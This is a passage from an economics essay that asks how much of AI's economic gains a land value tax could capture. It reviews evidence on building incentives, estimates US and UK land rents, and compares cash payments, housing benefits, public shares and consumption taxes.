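A land tax could still lower rents indirectly if it led to more building. The bill is the same whether or not the owner builds, so the tax does not change which use of the plot is most profitable, though its supporters often expect it to force the owners of empty lots and car parks to put them to use. An owner who is short of cash may have to sell to someone who will build, and cheaper land means a builder has to borrow less. Otherwise, the tax pushes owners to build mainly by making it expensive to wait.

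Suppose the owner of an empty plot can either build a small block now, which leaves a site rent of $10,000 a year, or wait ten years and build a tower, which leaves $18,000 a year. The interest rate is 5%, and rents do not otherwise grow.

| Value of the plot today | No tax | 5% land tax |
|---|---|---|
| Build the small block now | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Wait ten years for the tower | $221,000 | $69,000 |

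The tax leads the owner to build at once instead of waiting, because waiting means paying tax for ten years on the value of a tower that doesn't yet exist. Around 1980, Brian Bentick and David Mills made this a standard criticism of land taxes, because the city gets homes sooner but may never get the more valuable building. The criticism has less force when an owner is only betting on higher prices. If buyers come to expect growth of 4% instead of 2%, the price of the original plot triples without a tax but rises by only a third with one, so there is much less to gain from holding land in the hope that prices rise.

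Nielsson and colleagues looked for such effects in Denmark and found none. Owners were no more likely to build on empty plots where the tax had risen. Total housing space did not respond either, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 1% over nine years for each percentage point of tax. Existing owners did not sell more often, though the share of homeowners over 60 fell, apparently because older people chose to move to places with lower taxes. This is good evidence that small increases in a land tax neither discourage nor encourage building. It is weaker evidence about large increases, because most of the changes were a fraction of a percentage point and, since prices did not fall, builders did not get cheaper land.

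Cutting taxes on buildings is a more promising way to lower rents. For instance, a landlord might consider adding a floor that costs $200,000 and needs to earn $16,000 a year to cover upkeep, wear and a normal return. The new flats would let for $18,000 a year, but a 2% property tax adds $4,000 to the yearly cost, so the landlord doesn't build. If the city raises the same revenue from land instead, the extra floor doesn't raise the tax bill, so the landlord builds it. Once enough landlords have done this, rents gradually fall towards $16,000. Even a low rate can discourage building, because owners pay it every year. Neidle calculates that a tax of 0.48% a year on whole properties is equivalent to an upfront tax of about 16% on the value an improvement adds.

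A split-rate tax is a partial step towards a land value tax because it taxes land at a higher rate than buildings. Virginia and Kentucky passed laws in April 2026 that let municipalities adopt one, according to Doucet. Brueckner (1984), in *A Modern Analysis of the Effects of Site Value Taxation*, models the long-run effects of such a switch on building, land values and housing prices. Tenants gain more if a whole region switches than if one small town does. A single town's extra homes hardly affect rents across the region, and its landowners may keep most of the benefit.

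### Pittsburgh's building boom

The best-known test is Pittsburgh, which in 1979–80 raised its tax rate on land to more than five times the rate on buildings. Oates and Schwab (1997), in *The Impact of Urban Land Taxation*, compared 15 cities and found that building permits in Pittsburgh rose by about 70% in the 1980s, while the other cities had no such boom. But Pittsburgh had not cut its tax rate on buildings, so the boom cannot have come from a lower tax on new construction. Oates and Schwab thought the main cause was a shortage of office space, and that the land tax helped by letting the city avoid increases in other taxes that might have held building back.

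The boom also involved offices more than homes. Bourassa (1987), in *Land Value Taxation and New Housing Development in Pittsburgh*, found that lower tax rates on buildings led to more housing. The rate on land had no statistically significant effect, although the two rates tended to change together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

Later researchers compared towns across Pennsylvania, about twenty of which have used split rates. Banzhaf and Lavery (2008) studied how these places grew in *How "Smart" is the Split-Rate Property Tax?*. The Schalkenbach Foundation, which promotes land taxes, puts the resulting increase in housing density at 2–5 percentage points in *What happened when PA taxed land*. A pattern across many towns is stronger evidence than one city's boom, but several of these towns adopted the tax hoping to reverse an economic decline, so they may have differed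 from their neighbours from the start. The studies also measure buildings and permits rather than rents. Together with the Danish results, they suggest that a land tax helps tenants most when it replaces a tax on buildings.

### Finding a better use for a site

The economists Bryan Caplan and Zachary Gochenour object in *A Search-Theoretic Critique of Georgism* (2012) that a heavy land tax could make sites less useful over time, because somebody has to discover what land is good for. Oil under a field is part of the value of the unimproved land, yet nobody will drill test wells if the government takes everything they find. The same goes for working out that a car park would make a good site for a clinic.

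Suppose our plot has a one in two chance of suiting a clinic, which would raise its rent from $10,000 to $20,000. Finding out would cost $50,000 in surveys and planning advice.

| | Rise in the plot's price if the search succeeds | Expected gain, before the $50,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $333,333 | $166,667 |
| Tax of 5% of the price | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Tax of 80% of the rent | $66,667 | $33,333 |

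The search is still worthwhile with a 5% tax, but not with a tax of 80% of the rent. A searcher might do better than the table implies. If officials value the plot from the sale prices of neighbouring plots, a use that suits only this plot doesn't raise the tax, and the owner keeps the whole gain. A developer may also earn a profit on the clinic itself. Neither possibility helps much when the idea would work on every plot in the street, because competitors copy it and bid up the price of land.

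For oil and minerals, governments can pay for exploration or let the finder keep part of the proceeds. For city land, the objection is mainly a reason to tax well below the full rent. George would have let owners keep a small percentage of the rent as payment for collecting it. If they kept 5%, the expected gain from the search would be about $8,300, a sixth of the search's cost.

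## Estimating how much of AI's gains a land tax can reach

A tax that leaves owners part of the rent can still raise a lot of money if there is a lot of rent, but economists disagree about whether there is. Doucet quotes Paul Krugman, who accepts the theory behind the tax but doubts that land could fund a modern welfare state: "It's just not a big enough thing." Arnott and Zhang (2013) note in *The Aggregate Value of Urban Land in the Greater Los Angeles Region* that even some supporters of the tax suspect it might have paid for government only in 1879, when farming was the largest American industry.

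### What American land is worth

Most land is sold together with a building, so any national total for land value is an estimate. The easiest method is to subtract the cost of replacing the buildings, allowing for wear, from the value of the whole property. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) values owner-occupied homes at $47.9 trillion at the end of 2025, and its *Households; Residential Structures, Current Cost Basis, Market Value Levels* (2026) values the buildings at $29 trillion. That leaves $19 trillion for the land, or 40% of the total.

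Three more Federal Reserve series cover nearly all private property, land and buildings together, at the same date:

- *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Real Estate at Market Value, Level* (2026): $52.1 trillion
- *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Real Estate at Market Value, Level* (2026): $16.1 trillion
- *Nonfinancial Noncorporate Business; Real Estate at Market Value, Level* (2026): $17.3 trillion, which includes many landlords and farmers

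If land makes up 40% of this $85.5 trillion as well, it is worth about $34 trillion, slightly more than a year's GDP.

This estimate is probably too low. Any error in the value of the buildings causes an equal and opposite error in the value of the land, so if the Federal Reserve overvalues homes by 10% of their building cost, the land under them is worth $22 trillion instead of $19 trillion. Overvaluation is likely because an old building is often worth less than it would cost to replace. Doucet's example is a $10 million amusement park that buyers want to tear down to build flats. The method has also produced negative land values, for American corporations in 2009 and for Denmark in the late 1980s.

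Other researchers start from sale prices. *New Estimates of Value of Land of the United States* (Larson, 2015) used a hedonic model, which estimates from many sales how much each feature of a property, including its land, adds to the price. It valued all land in the 48 contiguous states at $23 trillion in 2009, including $1.8 trillion of federal land. *Data release for Accounting for Land in the United States* (Wentland, Ancona and colleagues, 2020) also used a hedonic model and valued private land at $35.5 trillion in 2016. But *For What It's Worth* (Wentland, Cornwall and Moulton, 2023) combined such a model with machine learning and got only $24.1 trillion for 2015.

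Land values did not rise by nearly half in a year, so most of that last gap must come from differences between the methods. The machine-learning model gave lower land values than the hedonic one in every region. It also did well when tested against sales of empty plots that it had not used. In 2014 the median empty plot sold for $47,500, and the combined method valued developed plots nearby at about $51,900. However, the data covered only 36 states and left out Texas, so the researchers had to infer its land values from neighbouring states.

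Estimates also depend on which land they cover. Larson put all land at about $25 trillion in 2005, while an earlier estimate that excluded government land came to about $11 trillion. If land has kept pace with GDP since 2015–16, the two estimates by Wentland and colleagues would be about $43 trillion and $61 trillion today. A cautious figure of $34 trillion and a high one of $60 trillion are therefore reasonable to work with.

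### From land value to yearly rent

The price formula also works in reverse. If owners already pay a yearly tax t on the price, rent is

R = P × (r − g + t)

American property taxes raised $615 billion in 2020, according to Wentland and colleagues. Suppose they now take about 1% of the value of land and buildings alike. With interest of 5% and growth of 2%, the cautious estimate of land value, $34 trillion, implies a pre-tax rent of 4%, or $1.36 trillion a year. Property taxes already take $340 billion of that.

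Doucet assumes that land yields its owners 5–8% of its price, based on what investors earn on whole properties. This may be too high for land, because buildings wear out and investors need more rent from them to make up for it. An investor who wants a total return of 5% a year needs only 3% in rent from land that gains 2% a year, but 7% from a building that loses 2% a year. A property whose value is half land and half building then yields 5%, although its land yields only 3%. The high estimate below still uses 5% for land.

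Rents could also be lower than prices suggest. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (2023) shows in a theoretical model that when productivity grows unevenly across the economy, land can stay more expensive than its future rents justify. If land were overpriced by a quarter, the true rent would be 20% below the estimate. Prices are volatile as well. Wentland and colleagues estimate that private land lost about 35% of its value between 2006 and 2011.

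### Revenue per adult

Governments would gain $204 billion from a further 1% tax on $34 trillion of land, rather than the full $340 billion. Buyers would deduct the new tax from their offers, and the land's value would fall to $27.2 trillion. The new tax would then raise $272 billion, while the existing property tax on land would raise $68 billion less than before.

The table compares this moderate tax with one that brings the government's total share of the rent to 85%, the level Doucet says most supporters favour. It assumes 270 million adults and full capitalisation.

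| | Cautious estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Land value today | $34 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Yearly rent | $1.4 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Rent as a share of GDP | 4% | 11% |
| **Further 1% tax:** extra revenue | $204 billion | $429 billion |
| Extra revenue per adult | $760 | $1,590 |
| Fall in land prices | 20% | 14% |
| **85% of rent:** extra revenue | $816 billion | $2.5 trillion |
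| Extra revenue per adult | $3,000 | $9,100 |
| Fall in land prices | 80% | 82% |

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. The moderate tax would cover 3–6% of that and the near-full tax 12–35%, before counting state and city spending. So Krugman is right that land could not fund the whole American government today, though $816 billion a year is still a large sum. The near-full tax would also cost landowners about $27 trillion on the cautious estimate, or a seventh of American households' net worth.

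Supporters sometimes leave out the fall in land prices that the tax would cause. The Center for Land Economics' *California Is Chasing Wealth That Has Feet* values California's land at $8.14 trillion and calculates that a 0.25% tax would raise $20 billion a year. Accounting for the fall reduces that only to about $19 billion. The omission matters more for the Center's claim that a rate of about 1% would cover the state's $87 billion health and human services budget. California already collects about $97 billion in property tax on property assessed at $9.1 trillion, according to Lassen News' *California's assessed property value reaches $9.1 trillion*. The Center thinks assessments capture only 44–60% of property's true value, so the existing tax is about 0.5–0.6% of that value. With that tax in place and owners earning 3% after tax, the new rate would have to be about 1.5% to raise $87 billion.

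Land is a larger part of the British economy. The Office for National Statistics puts its 2025 value at £6.9 trillion, just over half of the country's net worth of £13.3 trillion and more than twice its GDP. Official figures are revised here too. An earlier release put land at £7.1 trillion in 2024, but the newer one implies about £6.9 trillion for that year. If British owners also earn 3% after existing taxes, they keep about £207 billion a year. A new 1% tax would raise about £52 billion, or £940 per adult, once land prices had fallen by a quarter. Taking 85% of what owners now keep would raise £176 billion, about an eighth of government spending, or £3,200 per adult.

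### Following a dollar of AI profit

All these figures describe current rent. How much AI adds to it depends on who receives the profits and what they do with them. As an invented example, suppose an AI company makes a dollar of profit before bonuses. It pays 50 cents to shareholders and 20 cents to staff, and spends 30 cents on new data centres.

| Recipient | Receives | Becomes extra rent on sites |
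|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 50¢ | 1¢ |
| Staff | 20¢ | 4¢ |
| Suppliers | 30¢ | 1¢ |

Shareholders live all over the world and reinvest most of the money. If they spend 10 cents and a tenth of that goes on better locations, landowners receive 1 cent. They may put some of the rest into property, but buying a plot as an investment raises its price rather than its rent. Staff have about 14 cents left after income tax. If they spend 30% of it on housing in a city where hardly anyone can build, about 4 cents goes to landowners. Suppliers mostly pay for chips, power equipment and labour, though some of their money goes to landowners near factories, as it has in Dongtan.

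A tax of 85% would collect about 5 of the 6 cents that reach land. The moderate tax and the existing property tax would together collect about 2.4 cents on the cautious estimate. Six cents is also roughly what one would expect if people spent AI income like other income, since rent is 4–11% of GDP.

Landowners can gain more than AI workers spend, however. If ten AI engineers move into a neighbourhood of 100 similar rented homes and bid up the rent on each home by $5,000 a year, the engineers pay an extra $50,000, but the other 90 tenants have to match their offers and pay an extra $450,000. An 85% land tax would collect $425,000 of the $500,000 increase, most of it originally paid by the other tenants. This is a good argument for the tax, because the government could return the money to the tenants who lost it, but it doesn't mean that the tax has reached the AI company's profits.

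American wealth figures also suggest that most of the gains so far have gone to assets other than land. Between the end of 2022 and June 2026, the value of the shares that households own rose 92%, from $38.6 trillion to $74 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve. The value of their homes rose 19%, from $41.9 trillion to $49.8 trillion. Share prices were low in 2022, not every company owes its rise to AI, and higher interest rates may have held back home prices. But a land tax would have reached little of the $35 trillion that shareholders gained.

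### Whether all taxes come out of rents

Many followers of George would object that this arithmetic understates the base. The economist Mason Gaffney argued that all taxes come out of rents, so abolishing taxes on work and investment would raise land rents by as much as the government lost in revenue. A land tax could then collect that revenue instead.

A small town illustrates the reasoning. Its businesses produce 100. Workers will leave unless they take home 60, and investors will leave unless they receive 20 after tax. If taxes on both come to 10, landowners get the remaining 10. If the town abolishes those taxes, more workers and investors want to come, and they bid up land rents until they are again left with 60 and 20. Landowners then receive 20, and the town can tax away the extra 10.

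This works only if workers and investors can easily go elsewhere. When a whole country cuts its income tax, most workers already live there and have no better offer elsewhere. They may spend part of their higher take-home pay on location and keep the rest. If rents rise by only 40% of the lost tax revenue, a land tax cannot replace the other 60%.

The claim is more plausible for taxes on capital in a highly automated economy. If investors can build machines anywhere and insist on a certain return, a tax on machines eventually falls on something that cannot move, such as land. But the amount of rent still limits how much tax can be raised. If machines earn 95% of income as a normal return and land earns the other 5%, total taxes cannot exceed that 5% without driving investors away, even if every tax comes out of rents. The claim also doesn't cover the monopoly profits of a dominant AI company,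 which go to its shareholders.

### The Henry George theorem

Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz made the idea more precise in *Aggregate Land Rents, Expenditure on Public Goods, and Optimal City Size* (1979). They proved that, under certain conditions, a city's total land rent equals its spending on public goods, which are goods, such as a flood barrier, that one more resident can enjoy without leaving less for others. A 100% tax on land rent would then pay for all of them.

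Their model has residents commuting to the centre of a city, but a simpler town gives the same result. N workers on a fixed amount of land produce F(N). Each earns what one more worker would add, F′(N), so landowners receive F(N) − N·F′(N). The public good costs G, which leaves (F(N) − G)/N for each resident if they share everything equally. That amount is highest when a newcomer adds exactly as much as each resident consumes:

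F′(N) = (F(N) − G)/N, and therefore G = F(N) − N·F′(N)

The right-hand side is total land rent. For example, suppose F(N) is 100 times the square root of N and the flood barrier costs 500.

| Residents | Output | Left for each resident | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 700 | 4.1 | 350 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 500 |
| 196 | 1,400 | 4.6 | 700 |

Land rent falls short of the barrier's cost if the city has too few residents and exceeds it if there are too many. They are equal only at the best size, and a real city isn't guaranteed to be that size. The economist Nicolaus Tideman told Doucet that the theorem also fails if people have different tastes or if the benefits of a public good do not decline with distance. He says that funding services that get crowded, such as public transport, would require user fees as well as rising land values.

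These conditions rule out much of what modern governments do. National defence, which Doucet gives as an example of a public good, protects the whole country, so it gives a site in one city no advantage over a site in another. Pensions and cash payments are not public goods. AI services do not meet the conditions either, since a subscriber can use the same model in San Francisco or Gerlach. The theorem is a strong argument for funding a new railway line from the land values it creates, but it gives no reason to expect that land will capture everything people gain from AI.

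### Land on the other side of a border

A government can tax only the land inside its own borders. Suppose the staff of a call centre in the Philippines earn 100 and pay 10 of it in site rent. A foreign client replaces them with an AI service that costs 30, saving 70. Rents near the call centre fall by up to 10, so with an 85% land tax, the Philippine government loses up to 8.5 in revenue just as the workers need help. Some of the 30 paid to the AI company may raise rents in San Francisco, where the Philippines cannot tax them.

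A country without its own AI industry does not necessarily lose out. If its shops and hospitals buy cheap foreign AI and pass the savings on, residents have more to spend on good locations, and rents there could rise. Its land tax would also fall on foreigners who own land there. But a country that depends on selling office work abroad has little reason to expect rising land values to make up for the wages lost to AI.

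The same problem exists within the United States. Wentland and colleagues estimate that California, Oregon and Washington, with about 16% of the country's people, had about 27% of its private land value in 2015. If each state taxed its own land, the places that gained most from AI would also collect most of the revenue, whereas a national tax could share it. California does have the advantage that land can't move. The Center for Land Economics reports that six billionaires worth about $540 billion moved their tax residence out of the state before the cut-off date for a proposed wealth tax, but the state could still tax any land they own there.

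### What the future share of land would raise

Land's share of income may change once machines are far more plentiful. The next table shows the fixed-land model's results with an 85% tax after a tenfold increase in machines. Land initially earns either 10% or 5% of income, close to the high and cautious estimates above.

| σ between land and machines | Revenue as a share of income, starting from 10% | Starting from 5% |
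|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 29% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.4% |

American governments at all levels together spend more than a third of GDP. The tax could cover that only in the top row, where land and machines are poor substitutes, and only if land starts at 10%. Such a low σ is unlikely, so a government that counted on the land tax to replace its other taxes would be taking a big risk.

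A small share of a huge economy can still be a lot of money. At σ = 2, total rent roughly triples, so the tax raises about three times as much as it would today, and each dollar may buy far more of what machines produce. If the government taxed rent at 85% and divided the revenue equally among adults, each payment would cover 85% of the average site rent per adult, whatever σ turned out to be. But the land tax would collect almost none of the machine owners' far larger gain.

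## Deciding how to pay the money out

Santens and many other supporters of a land tax want the government to pay the revenue out in equal amounts. A common objection is that landlords would raise rents by as much as their tenants received. Whether landlords could do this depends on how much of the extra money people would spend on a better location, and on who has less to spend because of the tax.

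### Twenty cents of every dollar

Suppose a town has a fixed amount of land, its landowners live elsewhere, and tenants spend 20% of any extra income on location. If an outside charity gives each household $1,000 a year, tenants bid $200 more for their homes and spend the other $800 on other things. A landlord who raised the rent by the full $1,000 would lose the tenant, who would rather take a smaller home than give up everything else the money could buy.

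When residents fund the payments themselves, the payers have less to spend on location, so

change in rent per dollar = share recipients spend on location − share payers would have spent on it

| Who pays | Payers' share | Recipients' share | Change in rent per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity outside the town | 0% | 20% | +20¢ |
| Residents with the same habits | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Residents who spend less on location | 15% | 25% | +10¢ |
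| Residents who pay for the best addresses | 30% | 20% | −10¢ |

A payment funded by AI companies would be much like one funded by a charity, because the companies' shareholders spend little of their profits in the recipients' neighbourhoods.

Landowners pay the land tax, and in this example they live outside the town. Rents therefore again rise by 20 cents for each dollar paid out, but the government collects part of the increase. If it takes 85% of rent, it gets back 17 of the 20 cents. After it pays those out too and taxes the small rent increase that follows, tenants keep 96 cents of the original dollar and landowners get 4. With the moderate tax from the cautious estimate, which brings the government's share of rent to 40%, tenants keep 87 cents. If the landowners live in the town and have the same spending habits as everyone else, rents do not rise at all.

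Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh (2021), in *Universal Basic Income and the City*, simulate a basic income of $5,000 a year for every household in the New York area. When the money comes from outside the area, rents rise by 1–1.7%. At the model's median rent of $2,432 a month, the increase takes 6–10 cents of each dollar of basic income. It is limited partly because builders add homes and people work less. When a local income tax funds the payments, rents fall by 3%. Esmkhani and colleagues attribute the fall to the tax discouraging work and saving, which leaves the city poorer, so the lower rents are a weak argument for an income tax. A land tax would avoid that damage, though the payments themselves would still lead some people to work less.

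The model assumes the city's population is fixed, which matters a great deal for a local scheme. If anyone could collect $3,000 a year by moving to a particular city, newcomers would bid up rents until the city was no more attractive than anywhere else, and landlords could end up with nearly all the money. A national payment mostly avoids this, because people receive the same amount wherever they live in the country.

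### Housing benefits

Some studies find that landlords take most of a payment, but those payments were specifically for housing. Fack, in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, used a French reform of the early 1990s and found that each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rent by 78 cents. Fack attributes this to the supply of homes hardly responding. Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien (2023) compared similar French urban areas and found that housing subsidies raise rents even for tenants who do not receive them. They also found that supply responded over a longer period, at least for the smallest homes. A few years after France extended the subsidies, the number of one-room homes had grown and the rents of small homes had stopped rising significantly.

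In Britain, landlords absorbed much less. The government cut housing benefit for about a million households in 2011–12, at dates that depended on the month each claim began. *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2019) compared households whose benefit had already been cut with those whose cut was still to come. Rents barely moved, so tenants bore about 90% of the cut over the following months. They bore less than two-thirds of it where the old benefit had been generous for their needs, as it was for single people aged 25–34 who could claim for a flat rather than a room in a shared one. Stephen Gibbons and Alan Manning had earlier studied a mid-1990s cut that affected new claimants with high rents, and found that landlords bore 60% to two-thirds of it. Brewer and colleagues think the two findings are consistent, because people give up a spare room more readily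 than their only one.

American research on housing vouchers is just as mixed. Scott Susin estimated in 2002 that vouchers had raised other tenants' rents by 16%, but rents may have been rising faster anyway in the cities that received more vouchers. A 2015 study by Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross found no effect on average rents. A voucher's design seems to matter more than its size. According to *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, raising the rent ceiling across a metropolitan area mostly benefits landlords, whereas linking the ceiling to rents in each neighbourhood helps tenants move to places with less crime and poverty.

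A tenant with a housing benefit often has little reason to resist a higher rent. If the benefit covers rents up to $1,000 and the landlord raises the rent from $900 to $1,000, the tenant pays nothing extra. A tenant who receives $1,000 in cash instead would lose $100 from the same increase and may look for somewhere cheaper. Landlords would therefore probably get a much smaller share of a cash payment than the 78% of housing benefits that Fack found. France spends nearly €18 billion a year on housing benefits. In *Reforming personal housing benefits / housing allowances*, the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute, recommends merging them with other household benefits.

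### Trials with cash

To find out whether cash raises rents, a trial has to give it to a large part of a local market. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that did this in an area of rural Kenya with 653 villages. A charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly chose which groups of villages would have many recipients, and then which villages in each group would take part. In the peak year, the money came to over 15% of the participating villages' economic output, yet consumer prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Households that received nothing spent 13% more, largely because they earned higher wages.

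The results for land are less clear. Egger and colleagues estimate that land prices rose by 9–14%, but the margin of error includes zero. For the 14% estimate, it runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 35%. They find no significant effect on land rents. The payments were also temporary, and a year or two of higher rent adds little to the price of a plot. Nearly all the households farmed, and many local shops and mills could serve more customers without expanding. The trial is good evidence that cash need not cause general inflation, but we can learn little from it about rents in a crowded city.

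OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* describes a large American trial in a richer and more urban setting. From 2020 to 2023, 1,000 adults in 19 counties of Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients spent $52 a month more on rent than the control group, an increase of 8.6%. That is about 5 cents of each extra dollar they received, or 17% of the $310 increase in spending that the surveys recorded.

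Some recipients paid more for housing because they moved to a better home or stopped living with relatives, so the $52 doesn't measure how much landlords raised rents. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, 56% of recipients had moved by the third year, compared with 51% of the control group, and the money made people 4.2 percentage points more likely to pay for housing at all.

A trial like this could not detect a general rise in rents. Suppose a town has 10,000 rented homes and 50 recipients. If each recipient spends $52 more a month on rent, the town's total monthly rent goes up by $2,600, or 26 cents per home. If every tenant received the money, the total would go up by as much as $520,000. Even if rents did rise across the town, the control group would pay the higher rents too, so comparing the two groups would not show the increase. *On the UBI Paper* quotes John Arnold of the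 philanthropy Arnold Ventures, who calls the policy such trials test "Lucky Few Basic Income".

The trials are more informative about work, though they have limits there too. In the American trial, the payments reduced household earnings by about $2,500 a year, or roughly a fifth of the extra money. In Kenya, recipients worked no less than before. But the American recipients knew that the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs. Also, nobody paid higher taxes to fund the payments. Landry (2024) points out in *Guaranteed Income Pilots* that a government has to decide how to finance such payments, while a pilot can leave that question out.

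### Keeping up with the rent

A payment also has to keep its value. Governments usually raise benefits in line with average prices, which would work badly if AI made most things cheap but not land. Suppose the price of produced goods falls by 90% and rent doubles. The table shows the monthly cost of living for two households that keep buying the same things.

| | Average household | Household with high rent |
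|---|---|---|
| Rent before | $300 | $600 |
| Other spending before | $700 | $400 |
| Rent after | $600 | $1,200 |
| Other spending after | $70 | $40 |
| Total after | $670 | $1,240 |
| Change in cost of living | −33% | +24% |

A payment of $1,000 tied to average prices would fall to $670, while the second household would need $1,240 to live as it did before. Costs rise for any household that spends more than about 47% of its budget on rent. The table somewhat overstates how badly off these households would be, because they could buy more of the cheap goods or move somewhere smaller, though ten times as many gadgets would do little to help someone who can't pay the rent.

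Central banks normally try to stop average prices from falling. If they succeeded here, rent would triple and the prices of other goods would fall by 85%. The payment would stay at $1,000, and the household with the high rent would need about $1,850. The shortfall would be easier to overlook because nobody would have cut the payment.

A separate price index for poorer tenants would solve part of the problem. Another option is to pay out a fixed share of land-tax revenue. If the government taxed rent directly and rents doubled, the payment would double from $1,000 to $2,000. It would also fall when rents fell, so the government might base it on average revenue over several years. A tax on land prices would be less reliable, since its revenue also depends on interest rates.

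An equal payment would still not cover the rent in the most expensive cities. Paying residents of those cities more would attract more people and raise rents further, as a local payment does.

Growiec and colleagues consider linking a basic income to total output or to the stock of capital. If most income eventually comes from machines, a link to capital keeps recipients from falling behind the machines' owners, while a link to rents may not. In the earlier example, where σ was 2 and the number of machines rose tenfold, total rent roughly tripled while income from machines grew more than ninefold.

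### Cash, tax cuts, housing or shares

Suppose a land tax raises $3,000 per adult, which is about the cautious estimate for a tax of 85% of rent. Equal payments would give each adult $3,000. If the average income is $60,000, the government could instead cut income tax by 5 percentage points. Someone earning $200,000 would then gain $10,000, someone earning $20,000 would gain at most $1,000, and someone with no income would gain nothing.

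The tax cut encourages people to work, which matters while the economy still depends on human labour. As machines do more of the work, this matters less, and fewer people have wages to tax. A wage subsidy has the same weakness. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, a capital tax reduces income inequality less if it funds a wage subsidy than if it funds equal payments.

Public housing adds homes, whereas cash only increases demand for them. A city with $100 million could give 100,000 adults $1,000 each, or build 250 flats at $400,000 each on land it already owns. The flats would help 250 households a great deal and lower other people's rents very slightly. Building is therefore a good use of the money where homes are scarce and the city can build cheaply, but it takes years and someone has to decide who gets the flats. Subsidies for private housing can be hard to use. Local Housing Solutions'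 *Cash assistance for housing* reports that fewer than two-thirds of American families offered a voucher manage to use it, partly because many landlords refuse vouchers.

Public services protect people against rising prices better than cash does. If nursing still needs people and wages go up, a government that promises care has to pay the higher cost, whereas a fixed cash payment buys fewer hours of care. The land tax also recovers part of the cost of services that improve a place, such as a new railway line. Cash is better for things people can easily buy for themselves, since they know what they need.

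The government could also buy shares and give everyone an equal stake in the income from them, much as Alaska does with some of its oil money. Economists call broad ownership like this universal basic capital. It would partly make up for how little a land tax collects from the owners of machines. Investing $3,000 a year per adult for ten years at a 5% return would build up about $37,700 each, enough to pay $1,900 a year from then on. At 20%, which full automation might make possible, it would build up $77,900 and pay $15,600 a year. But people would receive nothing for the first ten years, when many might lose their jobs. The fund would also buy at market prices, which already include other investors' hopes for AI, so it could do badly even if AI did well.

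Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital because the income from it grows with the stock of capital, and because it spreads ownership as well as income. If a tax on capital funds cash payments instead, the owners keep the capital and have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. People would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or they would sell them in a bad year and ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues also expect a land tax that funds a basic income to reduce income inequality, but less reliably than a capital tax would. That ranking is tentative, since their framework does not include land.

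*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a simulation to measure how taxes and payments affect wealth inequality. Its measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Without redistribution, the coefficient settles at about 0.63. Taxes on wealth reduce it to about 0.15, but an income tax that funds a basic income barely changes it. Simulated governments that collect enough tax use their surpluses to build up a public fund of shares, while those that promise a basic income without enough revenue end up with debt that grows out of control.

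Cash payments still improve how people live, but they don't add to what people own, because people mostly spend the money. In the New York model, a basic income made incomes and spending more equal but wealth less equal, because poorer households felt less need to save. In the American trial, spending also rose, with no clear gain in net worth. Cash is therefore better for people who need help with this year's rent, while shares are better protection against a future in which most income goes to the owners of machines. A government that wanted both could keep cash payments level with tenants' living costs and invest the rest of the land tax revenue.

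## Comparing a land tax with taxes on AI companies, computing and consumption

A land tax would collect little from the owners of machines, who may end up with most of the income. A government that wants a share of that income needs a second tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers proposals ranging from fees on the water that data centres use to a tax on layoffs. Korinek and Lockwood sort such proposals by whether they in effect tax work, consumption, capital or economic rent, and ask which of these taxes can still raise money as AI takes over more of the economy.

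### Why taxes on work fade

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, such as income and payroll taxes. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such taxes can raise. Higher rates lead people to work less, so revenue peaks at some rate and then falls. If capital receives a share α of income, and people work ε% less when the part of their pay they keep falls by 1%, then

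maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

The table uses an ε of 0.5.

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

American taxes come to about a quarter of GDP. If labour's share of GDP fell to 30%, raising that much from work alone would take a tax rate of about 83%. But if output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 65% to 10%, the most that taxes on work could raise would still almost double in absolute terms. Taxes on work might therefore still pay for today's services, but not for a government that grows with the economy.

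### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax as long as people do most of the consuming. This tax falls on everything households buy, much like European value-added tax (VAT). They prove that a constant consumption tax at a rate τ has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at the rate τ/(1 + τ). If the consumption tax adds 25% to every price, $100 of wages or savings buys goods priced at $80 before tax. A 20% tax on wages and savings would leave the same $80 to spend. When wages disappear, the consumption tax is equivalent to the one-off tax on existing wealth alone.

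A consumption tax does not penalise saving. With a 25% tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or save the money for 30 years at 5% and buy $346 worth. That is 4.3 times as much, the same ratio as without the tax. A 20% tax on the interest would cut the return to 4%, and after 30 years the savings would buy a quarter less than without that tax. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood want to leave the normal return on capital untaxed for as long as possible.

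In an economy without wages, a consumption tax could in principle remove nearly all inequality. Suppose one of ten people owns all the machines and buys 100 units of goods a year. The government taxes consumption and divides the revenue equally among all ten.

| Tax added to prices | Units the owner buys | Units each of the others buys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 82 | 2 |
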